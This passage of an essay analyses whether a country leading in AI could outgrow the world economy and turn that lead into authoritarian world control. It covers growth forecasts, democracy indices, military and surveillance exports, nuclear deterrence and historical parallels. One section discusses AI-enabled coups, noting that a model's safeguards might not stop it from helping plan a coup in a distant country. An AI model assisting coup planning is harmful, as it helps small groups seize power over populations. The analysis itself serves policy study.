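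He can still imagine this happening in two ways. An alliance of democracies might try to leave authoritarian countries behind by extending its existing controls on chip exports, and a Chinese-led bloc might do the same to the democracies. Or a small group might seize power in the United States and use obedient AI systems to enforce the ban. This makes the argument more worrying when it comes to authoritarian rule, because an autocrat who wanted to keep technology in the country would face fewer independent courts, companies and voters able to stop him.

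### Whether the winners would stay together

Outgrowing the world would also set a dangerous precedent. If 100 people each controlled an equal part of the economy, and 51 of them formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc, and countries might refuse for the same reason.

Davidson replies that the members might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do, or that AI might help them make promises they couldn't break. A shared ideology such as democracy might also hold them together, because no smaller group of members would have a similar cause of its own. Finally, if the leader were a single country, its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away. Davidson finds the points about ideology and government the most convincing. An alliance has no government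 over its members, so the precedent should worry a group of democracies more than a single large autocracy.

He concludes that the country leading in AI probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a deliberate, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether any country will make that effort.

A single company would find it easier to turn down deals that helped its rivals, but it would start with far fewer factories and machines. Davidson estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. If a company with the only advanced AI acquired $1 trillion of it and had nine months before anyone caught up, its capital would have to double every month to overtake everyone else's. Davidson at first thought this unlikely, but later decided it was more plausible because the company's AI might improve a lot before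 it needed the factories.

### Whether AI would make secrets easier to keep

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks Davidson overestimates how much copying would help other countries. Today, spies, former employees and rival engineers spread technology at human speed. If AI made one country's technology advance 100 times faster than normal, six months there would bring as much progress as 50 ordinary years. Foreign engineers who needed a year to take apart and copy a new product would end up with something long out of date.

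Kokotajlo also expects leaks to become rarer. Thousands of people now know important details of how AI companies train their models, and any of them could leak those details by changing jobs, talking to a friend or taking a bribe. If AI systems did all the research inside a guarded data centre, there might be no human employees who knew the secrets. A company could probably stop its AI systems from leaking more easily than it could stop people across a whole industry. Kokotajlo therefore thinks that even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow the rest of the world, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it.

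Davidson agrees that spying would become harder, but he thinks most technology spreads because companies sell and publish things. A leading country that sold its robots abroad would give foreign engineers something to copy, however well it guarded its data centres. Those engineers would also have their own AI, even if it was a few months behind. If AI makes inventing things 100 times faster, it should speed up copying by a similar amount, because the copier starts with more clues.

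Their disagreement depends mostly on how long the lead lasts compared with how long it takes to build factories. If the leader could build most of the world's industrial capacity in six months, a six-month lead in AI might be enough. If building it took ten years, rivals would probably have equally good AI long before the leader finished.

### Resources in space

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that captured much of the rest would have far more energy than everyone else, no matter how the Earth's own resources were divided.

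Davidson thinks this could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country has much better technology than its rivals and produces 90% of world output. Eventually it would run out of important things to discover, and the others would catch up by copying. But if it had already taken 90% of the solar system's resources, it would still have nine times as much as everyone else combined, even after they all had the same technology.

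Space is less likely to give a country its lead in the first place. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if others saw what was happening and raced to claim the rest. It would get more only if arriving first gave it a large advantage. Forethought (2026) discusses several possible advantages in a podcast episode. Good orbits are scarce, a country that launches more often has more chances to learn from its mistakes, and one that can build things from material already in space doesn't need to launch them from Earth.

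The United States is currently well ahead in space launch. SpaceX alone launches nearly 80% of all payload sent into space, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026). Forethought's episode discusses how SpaceX's Starship rocket could raise the American share of launch capacity to around 99%, and whether a lead in space could make up for a Chinese lead in industry on Earth. But launching satellites is very different from running factories in orbit, which nobody has done on a large scale. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty also forbids countries from claiming territory in space, though other countries might be unable to enforce it against a state whose economy had far outgrown theirs.

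### Whether growth could speed up that much

Most economists do not expect AI to cause anything like this, as Davidson acknowledges. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu has estimated that AI will add about 1% to American output over ten years. *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (Guo and Xu, 2026) reports a more optimistic prediction by the International Monetary Fund that AI could add 4% to world output over the next decade and as much as 5.4% to American output. That would raise the American share of the world economy only from about 25% to 25.3%.

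Economists forecast modest growth even when they assume that AI will advance quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked 69 economists to consider a scenario in which, by 2030, AI works at the level of highly competent chief executives and robots can do every task in an autonomous factory. On average, the economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. If it happened, their median forecast for annual American growth by 2050 was 3.5%, compared with 2.5% in their overall forecast. AI experts expected 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. If the United States grew at 3.5% for 25 years while everyone else grew at 2.5%, its share of world output would rise from 25% to about 30%. At 5.3%, its share would reach about 40%, which is still too small for it to outgrow the rest of the world by refusing to trade.

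The economist Benjamin Jones explained why growth might stay slow when he reviewed Davidson's 2021 report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* Davidson had pointed out that yearly growth once rose tenfold, from about 0.3% to 3%, so a further rise to 30%, which would double incomes roughly every two and a half years, would have a kind of precedent. Jones replied that growth was close to zero for most of history, so anyone can get a larger or smaller multiple by choosing a different starting point. He argued that history shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson answered that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out growth of 3%.

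Jones mainly argues that whatever AI can't do well will hold back the rest of the economy. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. But because food became so cheap, agriculture shrank from about half of the economy to a couple of percent. Self-driving cars could replace drivers, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster. Similarly, an AI system that needed a larger particle collider to test its theories would have to wait for someone to build one.

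The size of this effect depends on how easily one kind of work can replace another. Suppose AI made half of all tasks infinitely productive while the same people went on doing the other half. Output would then rise by a factor of

2^(e / (1 − e))

where e is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and is less than 1. Davidson uses a value of two-thirds, which gives a fourfold increase. Jones expected a rise of only 50%, which corresponds to a value of about 0.37. Neither seems to count the people who would move from the automated tasks to the rest. If they all moved, output could double even if no task could replace any other, so Jones's figure is probably too low.

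He also expects resistance from airline pilots, who don't want their skills to become worthless, and from doctors, lawyers and public-sector unions, who would fight to keep their jobs. Davidson answers that if even one region allowed AI to automate its economy, that region would grow until others copied it or it dominated the world. Resistance in most countries could therefore help a single country outgrow them, and an autocracy might find it easier than a democracy to ignore resistance at home.

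Jones wrote that machine learning was nowhere close to taking over general cognitive work. That claim is harder to defend now than it was in 2021, but his argument about bottlenecks does not depend on it. He also accepted that ten years of 30% growth would be more plausible than a century of it.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Damon Binder, 2026) makes a strong case for fast growth, assuming no new technology except AI that can do human work. Binder uses government tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017 to calculate how quickly they could expand if robots replaced all the workers. He finds that production could double about once a year, or in somewhat under two years allowing for construction time. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have no one to staff them. An automated economy could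 instead use most of its output to build more factories and robots. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock and replaced labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

Binder thinks a few tasks that only people can do would not prevent this. If people had to do one task in 20, workers displaced from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers. Raw materials would not stop it either, because mining makes up only about 1% of output. Oil would run short, though, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double.

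Binder and Jones could both be right, because Binder counts physical goods and Jones discusses the value of everything people buy. If robots became as cheap as corn, a country could produce a hundred times as many robots without a large increase in its official output. For a country that wanted to overpower others, the number of robots would matter more than official output.

In Binder's analysis, however, growth is steady once the economy is fully automated. A country that automated two years before its rival would eventually quadruple its output relative to the rival's, but its relative lead would then stop growing unless technology also improved. If the two countries started with 60% and 40% of their combined output, the leader would end up with about 86%. With a six-month lead, it would end up with only 68%. Binder also estimates that electricity generation would take about four years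 to double and another two to double again. A head start of a few months is therefore not enough on his figures, and Kokotajlo's scenario requires much faster growth than today's industrial methods could provide.

Nobody has run a large industry without people, so Binder's result shows what today's machinery would allow if AI could operate all of it. He says current AI is not close to doing that. The economists' forecasts could hold for many years and then fail suddenly.

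### Who leads now

The United States produces about 25% of world output and China about 20%, according to Davidson's figures. Adjusted for China's lower prices, its economy is already larger than that of the United States.

The American lead in computing power is much bigger. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers the group had identified, and China had 15%. The group's list covered only about 10% to 20% of the world's total. The United States also attracted $67.2 billion of private investment in AI in 2023, 8.7 times as much as China, according to the Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality*.

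China's AI models are nevertheless close behind. The IMF's *China's Emerging Economic Engine* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the gap between the leading American and Chinese models had narrowed to 2.7% by March 2026. A difference in test scores is hard to convert into time, but Epoch estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. A few months earlier, it had estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the best models of any kind.

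Rhodium Group says that China has concentrated on spreading cheap open-weight models that come close to the best, largely because American export controls limit its access to chips. As long as companies keep releasing such models, no country can keep AI of that quality to itself. But the developers could stop releasing them, and being three months behind the best models would matter far more if AI research sped up greatly.

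China also installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than all other countries combined, according to CSIS's *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* If AI could suddenly operate any machine, the country with the most factories might benefit more than the country with slightly better AI. Davidson likewise thinks China could gain a majority of world output if superintelligence required a massive industrial build-up.

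Guo and Xu argue that China cannot lead an AI industrial revolution, because the way it governs its economy produces weak demand, too much industrial capacity and falling prices. These are serious problems for an economy that needs customers, but they might matter less in an automated economy that used most of its output to build more machines.

### Poor countries and the end of catch-up growth

No poor country is likely to lead in AI, but the gap between rich and poor countries affects how many could remain independent of whichever country does. Since 2000, poorer countries have on average grown faster than richer ones, narrowing that gap, and many projections assume this will continue. *Global Inequality by 2050* (Bothe, Chancel and colleagues, 2025, updated April 2026) uses projections in which income per person rises by 170% in low-income countries between 2023 and 2050 and by only 48%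 in high-income countries. That is about 3.7% a year compared with 1.5%, and it would nearly halve the ratio between their average incomes. Because population is also projected to grow much more in low-income countries, their total output would rise almost fivefold, while that of high-income countries would rise by about half.

These projections assume that social, economic and technological trends broadly follow historical patterns, so they don't show what would happen after a sudden change in AI. Even on this assumption, the share of all income after taxes and benefits that goes to the poorest half of the world's people would rise only from 9.7% in 2023 to 11.1% in 2050, partly because inequality within countries would increase.

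Two development organisations fear that AI will reverse the trend. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution. In 1800 there was almost no income gap between the world's regions, but by 1900 the industrial powers were much richer than everyone else. Average income in Singapore is already nearly 200 times that in Afghanistan. Across Asia and the Pacific, about a quarter of people are offline, and fewer than one in five rural residents can do a simple calculation in a spreadsheet.

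The Center for Global Development adds that AI could close the usual routes out of poverty. Countries such as Bangladesh have grown by moving farm workers into factories that make clothes for export, and India and the Philippines have built large call-centre and IT service industries. Machines could take over both kinds of work. By some estimates, Bangladesh could lose up to 60% of its garment jobs to automation by 2030.

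AI might also help poor countries for a while. In his exchange with Jones, Davidson notes that highly skilled people who move to poor countries usually still earn high salaries, which suggests that a shortage of skills helps keep those countries poor. Cheap AI could supply some of those skills. Jones doubts that it would solve the larger problems of corruption, conflict and insecure property rights.

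Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would slow or end catch-up growth even in a well-governed country. Poor countries have been able to grow quickly because they have many workers and too few machines, so a new machine there makes a large difference and can earn its owner a good return. If robots did all the work, a factory would gain nothing from being near those workers. Each country's income would depend on how much capital its people already owned. If the average person had $400,000 of capital in one country and $10,000 in another, and both earned and reinvested the same return, the ratio would stay at 40 to 1 however fast they grew.

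Countries with valuable natural resources might still catch up to some extent. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there, not the local workforce. But natural resources earn only about 5% of world income. Trammell and Patel calculate that even if the poorest countries owned all of them, those countries' share of world income would probably not exceed 5% for a long time. They actually own much less, since foreigners hold a large part of the developing world's resources, including about half of South Africa's.

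## How an authoritarian state could turn an economic lead into world control

To control the world, the government of a country with a larger economy than all others combined would still have to use that output to conquer other countries, make them dependent or win over their leaders, and some of those countries have nuclear weapons. The result would be authoritarian rule only if that government were authoritarian.

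### China overtaking, or American democracy failing

China is already authoritarian, so the main doubt is whether it could overtake the United States, which leads in AI. The uncertainty about the United States is mostly whether it would become authoritarian.

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classes China as a closed autocracy, the least democratic of V-Dem's four categories. It moves the United States from liberal democracy, the top category, to electoral democracy for the first time in over 50 years. The US score for liberal democracy fell by 24% in 2025, to 0.57 out of 1, and the country's rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179. The score for Congress as a check on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while the score for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. The election scores still describe the 2024 vote, because V-Dem reassesses them only in election years.

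Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) rates the United States less harshly. The country lost three points but still scored 81 out of 100, while China scored 9. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) divides the American score into 32 out of 40 for political rights and 49 out of 60 for civil liberties. A country needs about 70 points to count as Free, according to The New Republic's *A Shocking Third Report Gives U.S. Democracy Another Terrible Score*, so the United States could lose several more points and remain in that category.

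By V-Dem's count, 74% of the world's people lived in autocracies at the end of 2025, up from 50% in 2005. Freedom House finds that 21% live in countries it rates Free, down from 46% two decades ago. India, with about 18% of the world's population, accounts for much of both changes. V-Dem classifies India as an electoral autocracy, meaning that its elections are not free and fair enough to count as democratic. If V-Dem counted India as a democracy, the share of people living under autocracy would be about 56%.

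A country's share of world output matters more for world control than its share of world population. Nord and colleagues also calculate an average democracy score that weights each country by the size of its economy. This average has fallen by more than 36% from its peak of 0.60 in 2000 and is at its lowest level in over 50 years. The sharp drop in 2025 came mainly from the United States.

Critics question whether such scores are reliable. KUOW's *Trump is dismantling democracy at unprecedented speed, global report finds* quotes a White House spokeswoman who called V-Dem "blatantly biased". The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued more specifically in 2024 that experts who believe democracy is declining everywhere may mark down the country they know best.

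*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether thinking about the trend in world democracy changes how experts rate the trend in the country they specialise in. About half of 334 V-Dem experts rated the world first, and the rest rated their country first. Rating the world first lowered the average rating for the expert's country only from 0.35 to 0.31, which could easily be chance. Oddly, it lowered ratings of the trend in local restaurants more, from 0.71 to 0.63. The result is somewhat reassuring, but V-Dem published the study itself, and one survey question is a much weaker influence than years of reading about democratic decline.

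The midterm elections of November 2026 were some evidence against the pessimists' view. Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). Many political scientists had expected prominent Republicans to deny that the results were legitimate, but *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms* (Langfitt, 2026) reports that this did not happen and that President Trump said he would accept the results. In *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee, 2026), the political scientist Frances Lee says the election worked as midterms normally do, as a check on an unpopular president.

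Others are more cautious. Kenworthy (2026), in *The 2026 US Midterms*, estimates turnout at 49%, which is high for a midterm, but thinks the threats to democracy remain. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who helps run a survey of experts on American democracy, told Langfitt that voters were mostly rejecting Trump's handling of the economy and the war in Iran, not his treatment of democratic institutions. Voters in Hungary and Serbia also removed ruling parties with autocratic leaders in 2026, largely because of living standards, unemployment and poor public services. Elections can therefore reverse democratic erosion even when few people vote to save democracy. A government whose AI economy kept everyone comfortable would be harder to vote out.

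Past freedom ratings give a rough idea of how the risk of an authoritarian America taking the lead compares with the risk of an authoritarian China doing so. Of the 87 countries that Freedom House rated Free in 2005, 11 (about 13%) lost that rating over the next two decades. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has an 80% chance of pulling ahead of everyone else and China has the other 20%. If American democracy had a 13% chance of failing, there would be about a 10% chance of an authoritarian America in the lead, compared with a 20% chance of an authoritarian China. The two risks would be equal if American democracy had a 25% chance of failing. The 13% figure probably overstates how often democracies have failed, because most countries that lose the Free rating do not become dictatorships, but AI may make history a poor guide.

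The danger would remain even if the United States took the lead and its democracy survived the race. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that a democracy that dominated the world could well become autocratic once it no longer needed people's labour for its economy or its army. The risk would last as long as the country's dominance. If its democracy had a 1% chance of failing each year, it would have a 63% chance of failing within a century, and by then no other country could help to restore it.

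An authoritarian United States might also meet less resistance at first than China would. American forces have bases in dozens of countries. Allied governments depend on American weapons, software and intelligence, and might need years to replace them even if they recognised the danger immediately. Governments that already distrust China are more likely to prepare for a Chinese attempt at dominance than for an American one.

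### Buying military superiority

The most direct way to use a larger economy is to build a larger army. Suppose a country produces 80% of world output and spends 5% of its output on its military. The other countries combined would have to spend 20% of theirs to match it. If the country produced 95% of world output, the others would have to spend 95% of theirs, which would leave almost nothing for food and housing.

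Automated factories could also switch to making weapons quickly. In 1944 the United States built about 96,000 military aircraft, well over the combined total for Germany and Japan, largely in factories that had made cars or had not existed a few years earlier. It had to train millions of people to build and fly them. If robots ran the factories and AI flew the aircraft, a government could expand its forces about as fast as its industry.

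Total output is an unreliable measure of military power. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that China produced about a third of world output in 1820 and Britain about 5%. Yet Britain easily won the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842. Most of China's output was food that its people ate, while Britain had steam-powered gunboats and better artillery. A country that led in AI weapons might therefore defeat others well before it produced most of the world's output.

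Poor countries would find it hardest to resist because they have little to spend on defence after meeting basic needs. Many also buy their weapons from a great power. An air force that flies foreign jets needs foreign spare parts, missiles and software updates, so the supplier can ground it by withholding them.

### Refusing access to AI

A country with an economic lead might be able to control others without using its army. Carvalho warns that AI companies could launch the equivalent of a national strike against a country by cutting off the systems it depends on. If foreign AI systems did most of a country's accounting, programming, medical diagnosis and logistics, their owner could withdraw that labour in an afternoon, without the pressure of lost wages that human strikers face.

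Carvalho is mainly concerned with powerful companies. In an authoritarian state, the government would probably decide whom those companies served, so it could threaten to cut other countries off. It might rarely have to carry out the threat, because governments that expected to be cut off would avoid provoking it.

Countries can protect themselves if they have time to build substitutes. When Visa and Mastercard suspended operations in Russia in 2022, cards that Russian banks had already issued kept working inside the country, because Russia had set up its own payment system several years earlier. Similarly, a foreign company cannot switch off an open-weight model that already runs on a country's own computers. But the model would become outdated, and the country would still need chips to run it.

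Poor countries have fewer alternatives. *AI's Political Impact* describes a minister who has to choose between buying chips, models and cloud services from a few leading countries and building them at home. Buying gets her country advanced AI sooner but may make it too dependent on foreign suppliers. Building is expensive and does not always work, partly because a country that makes its own models may still have to import the chips.

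### Buying assets and allies

A country that had far outgrown everyone else could buy influence over poor governments very cheaply. Suppose its economy produced $100 trillion a year and a small country's produced $20 billion. A payment worth 5% of the small country's output could transform that government's budget but would cost the richer country only $1 billion, or 0.001% of its output. It could pay a hundred such governments for 0.1% of its output. In return, it might ask for ports, mines, military bases or votes in international organisations.

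Buying property gives a foreign state influence only while the local government respects the purchase. In 1875 Egypt's heavily indebted ruler sold Britain 44% of the shares in the company that ran the Suez Canal. British troops occupied the country seven years later, partly to protect interests like this one. But in 1956, after the last British troops had left, Egypt nationalised the company. Britain, France and Israel invaded, then withdrew under pressure from the United States and the Soviet Union, so Egypt kept the canal. No country could put that kind of pressure on a state that had outgrown all the others.

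Foreign wealth can also help to overthrow the government of a much poorer country. The United Fruit Company, an American firm, owned large areas of Guatemala in the early 1950s. After the elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, began to redistribute its unused land, the company lobbied the US government against him, and in 1954 the CIA organised a coup that removed him. Historians disagree about how much the company's interests mattered compared with American fear of communism.

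### Exporting surveillance

A leading state could also help friendly rulers stay in power by supplying them with AI surveillance technology. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected data on worldwide trade in this technology and found that China exports substantially more of it than any other country. According to Wired's report on a 2023 version of the study, Chinese companies had 201 export deals for facial recognition and American companies had 128. Strong demand from the Chinese government may have given Chinese companies their advantage.

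Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than strong democracies to import surveillance AI, and more likely to buy it from China, especially after unrest. In the earlier version, Beraja and colleagues found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States or in imports of other advanced technologies from China. The purchases also coincided with a broader decline in the importing countries' institutions, but this does not show that the technology caused it. A ruler who has decided to weaken the courts may buy cameras at the same time, and might have succeeded without them.

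The exports give China influence over other governments only if those governments come to depend on them. A ruler whose police use foreign AI may need the supplier to repair it, update it and interpret the results. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that employees of the Chinese company Huawei had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia to spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. A supplier that knew whom the ruler was watching, and could switch the system off during a protest, would have great power over him. If a single country made all the best systems, he might not be able to find another supplier. Citizens of poor countries would also have more trouble stopping such purchases, because those countries often have fewer independent courts and journalists to expose the deals.

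### Why AI-enabled coups might begin in poor countries

The first AI-enabled coups may happen in countries that use advanced AI but do not make it. An AI company's safeguards mostly reflect the laws and political pressures of its own country. When Anthropic disagreed with the US Department of War in 2026 about mass surveillance, the limits it insisted on protected Americans but not people elsewhere. A model that refused to help plan a coup in Washington might be less likely to refuse a similar request about a distant country its developers had never considered. A foreign government or company could also supply the AI to a small group of plotters in exchange for minerals or political support.

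Once someone had shown that the methods worked, others could use them in richer countries. The coups would also help the state that sponsored them, since each new ruler would owe his position to foreign technology and might lose power without it.

This argument is plausible but untested. Coups have long been more common in poor countries, so the first one that used AI would probably happen in a poor country whatever safeguards AI companies had. Poor countries also have fewer automated weapons and government systems for a plotter to take over, so AI would mainly help with planning, spying and propaganda. Soldiers would still be human and could refuse to take part. A developer could also train its models to refuse to help with a coup anywhere.

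### Nuclear weapons and rival coalitions

Even a much richer enemy has reason to fear the nine countries that have nuclear weapons. Suppose one of them could fire 100 warheads in retaliation for an invasion. A missile defence that stopped 95% of them would let through about five, enough to destroy several cities. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 100, the defence would need about a 99.9% chance of stopping each one.

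A huge technological lead might eventually let a state overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. AI could help track submarines and mobile launchers, and automated factories could build millions of interceptors. But the attacker could not test the whole system in a real war beforehand, and one mistake might lead to the destruction of its capital city. It would probably be safer to leave nuclear states alone while dominating everyone else.

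Nuclear weapons are also of little use against gradual pressure. A government might threaten nuclear war to stop an invasion, but the same threat would not be credible if the leading state were only buying up ports in neighbouring countries or cutting off the government's access to AI services. Most countries have no nuclear weapons anyway, and many of them rely on a promise of American protection, which would not help if the United States were the threat.

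Weaker countries can also combine their forces. Coalitions defeated Napoleon, and Germany twice in the twentieth century. A coalition could outproduce a country with 40% of world output but not one with 80%, so its members would have to act early, while the danger still looked uncertain. Each would be tempted to leave the effort to the others.

In the third century BC, the Chinese state of Qin had six main rivals, which together were much stronger than Qin had been when it began to expand. They formed alliances against it several times, but the alliances failed as Qin bribed their ministers, made separate deals and attacked them one by one. By 221 BC it had conquered them all. A state that led in AI could use the same methods with far more money, and could use AI to identify what each government wanted and negotiate with it.

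Countries that supply essential parts have a better chance of resisting than poor countries. Forethought cites Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, whose chip factories and chipmaking machines would take a long time to replace. These countries could refuse to supply a state that tried to dominate them. Their bargaining power would be greatest early on and would disappear once the leading state could make everything itself. They would also have to keep that state from seizing their factories.

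### The cost of ruling the conquered

Winning a war is often easier than ruling afterwards. The United States removed the Taliban from power in Afghanistan within a few months in 2001, then spent about 20 years and $2 trillion trying to keep them out, and failed. The military analyst James Quinlivan found in 1995 that governments facing determined resistance have often needed around 20 soldiers or police officers for every 1,000 people. At that ratio, occupying countries with a total of 7 billion people would take 140 million troops, several times as many as all the world's armies have today.

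Robots could make this much cheaper. In Binder's example, a robot worker costs $30,000. At that price, 140 million robots would cost $4.2 trillion, or roughly 4% of what the world now produces in a year. Nobody knows whether robots could police a hostile city, and they would need repairs, electricity and reliable information. But for a country that produced most of the world's goods, the expense would not be the main obstacle.

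A dominant state could also control most other countries without occupying them. Around 1900, the British governed about 300 million people in India with only about 1,000 senior civil servants, relying mostly on Indian soldiers, clerks and princes. To stay dominant, a state would only have to stop other countries from building advanced AI or powerful weapons, but it would have to keep enforcing that ban. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men, but Germany openly broke the limit in 1935 and the other powers did not use force to stop it. AI inspectors might be harder to deceive than human ones and less likely to become lax over time.

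### Attack before the lead is secure

Rivals who expected to lose their independence might attack the leading country before its lead grew. Suppose a government thinks it has a 30% chance of staying independent if it attacks that country's data centres and power plants now, and a 10% chance if it waits until the country is ten times as strong. Attacking could look like the better choice even though it would probably fail. Japan made a similar calculation in 1941. An American oil embargo threatened to cripple its navy, and the United States was building ships much faster than Japan could, so Japan's leaders attacked Pearl Harbor while they still had a chance.

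Other countries would probably have some warning. Forethought expects spying and hacking to make it very hard for a country to hide a sudden acceleration in AI. New power stations and robot factories would also be visible from satellites. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain dominance through AI, and that the threat of sabotage might deter everyone from trying.

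The possibility that rivals would intervene is a strong objection to plans that need many years of industrial growth, because rivals would have time to act. The objection is weaker if most of the lead comes from better software, since rivals might not understand how far behind they were until it was too late, and they could not be sure that bombing a few data centres would destroy every copy of the model. A government with nuclear weapons could also threaten to retaliate against an attack.

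### Britain's industrial lead

Britain's lead in the nineteenth century was one of the largest any country has had. Around 1860, it had about 2% of the world's people but produced roughly half the world's iron and coal. Its navy was by far the strongest. It used these advantages to conquer much weaker places. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an army under British command lost about 50 men and killed around 12,000, many of them with machine guns and modern artillery. The empire eventually covered about a quarter of the world's land.

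But Britain never came close to ruling the other great powers. It led in industry but not in total output. Its army was small by European standards, and its economy grew by only about 2% a year, so other countries had decades to respond.

Other countries mostly responded to Britain's industrial lead by copying its technology. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating until the 1820s and restricted exports of machinery until 1843, but these measures did not work well. In 1789 a mill worker named Samuel Slater memorised the design of spinning machines and took it to the United States, where he helped set up a successful cotton mill. Later, British companies sold machines abroad and British investors paid for foreign railways. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from 23% in 1880 to 14% in 1913, while the American share rose to 32%.

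To rule the world, Britain would have needed to grow too fast for its rivals to catch up by copying, or to keep its technology at home for much longer. It would also have needed enough soldiers to conquer and hold Germany, Russia and the United States. AI might provide both the fast growth and the soldiers. An authoritarian government could also keep its technology at home more easily than Britain could, because many merchants and manufacturers in the British parliament favoured free trade.

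### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It also had the largest economy, since the war had wrecked those of its main rivals. Some people wanted to use this advantage, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of nuclear weapons. President Truman's government proposed such control in 1946 but did not attack when the Soviet Union refused.

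One reason the United States did not turn its early nuclear monopoly into world control is that the monopoly was weaker than it sounds. The country had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, and each would have taken a team of specialists days to assemble. Bombing Soviet cities would have killed enormous numbers of people without necessarily defeating the Soviet army, which could have invaded Western Europe in response. The United States also could not have occupied the Soviet Union. After the war, American soldiers overseas protested to be sent home, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947.

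The American nuclear monopoly also ended sooner than the United States expected. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably test its first bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one the following month, helped by spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb. A government that led in AI could be just as wrong about how long its lead would last, and might therefore act too slowly or too recklessly.

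To rule the world in the 1940s, the United States would have needed more bombs, a longer nuclear monopoly and a way to occupy a vast hostile country. It would also have needed leaders willing to start another world war when voters and soldiers wanted peace. An authoritarian government with automated forces would not have to persuade either group. American restraint is therefore some evidence of how a democracy with human soldiers behaves, but it would be unwise to expect the same from a dictator who did not need human soldiers.

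### How world control would help a regime to last

A regime that ruled the world could no longer lose a war to a foreign rival or fall behind a richer one. In an earlier example, an autocracy had a 37% chance of lasting a century because AI had removed the threats from insiders and revolt, leaving a 1% yearly risk of falling. If half of that remaining risk came from foreign pressure, world control would raise the chance to about 61%.

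A world government would also leave opponents with nowhere to go. Lenin returned to Russia from Switzerland in 1917, and Ayatollah Khomeini returned to Iran from France in 1979. While abroad, both could write and organise where their governments could not easily arrest them. Ordinary people can also weaken a regime by leaving. After Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989, tens of thousands of East Germans escaped to the West, and those who stayed behind became bolder in demanding change. Under a world government, people could not leave or compare their lives with those of freer people elsewhere. Caplan's point that dictatorships have to learn from freer countries to keep up would no longer apply.

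None of this would protect the regime from its own officials, generals or subjects. Qin conquered its last serious rival state in 221 BC. After the first emperor died in 210 BC, his courtiers forged an order that made the heir kill himself. Rebellions spread across the country, and the dynasty fell 15 years after its victory.

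## Which policies would lower the risk and where they conflict

A regime that controlled the world's AI and weapons would be very hard to remove, so most proposals try to stop one from forming. Within a country, the government could spread the income from AI, the ownership of AI companies or the power to command AI systems more widely. Internationally, governments could help poorer states keep up or try to stop autocracies from taking the lead. Some of these policies conflict. For instance, American chip controls aimed at China also make it harder for a Brazilian company to build its own data centre.

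### Taxing AI profits and fortunes

Taxes could directly reduce the concentration of wealth, but the faster AI progresses, the higher they have to be. In the earlier example of a group that earns 15% a year while everyone else earns 10%, a yearly tax of about 4.3% on the group's wealth would stop its share from rising. If the group doubled its wealth every year and everyone else still earned 10%, the tax would have to be 45%. No democracy now taxes wealth every year at close to that rate. Japan took up to 90% of its largest fortunes in a single levy after the Second World War, but under American occupation.

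Companies can also move their profits abroad. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals, which should make tax havens less useful. After pressure from the US government, they agreed in January 2026 to exempt American companies from much of it. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the exemption matters a great deal for taxing AI profits.

Researchers at Oxford proposed a "windfall clause" in 2020, under which an AI company would promise to give away part of any enormous future profits. Suppose a company pledged half of its profits above 1% of world output (about $1.1 trillion). If it made $3.1 trillion in profit, it would owe $1 trillion, or roughly $120 for every person on Earth. Companies might agree to the pledge because it costs almost nothing today. But Huang and Manning object in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that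 by the time the money was due, the company might be powerful enough to avoid paying.

### Giving citizens shares

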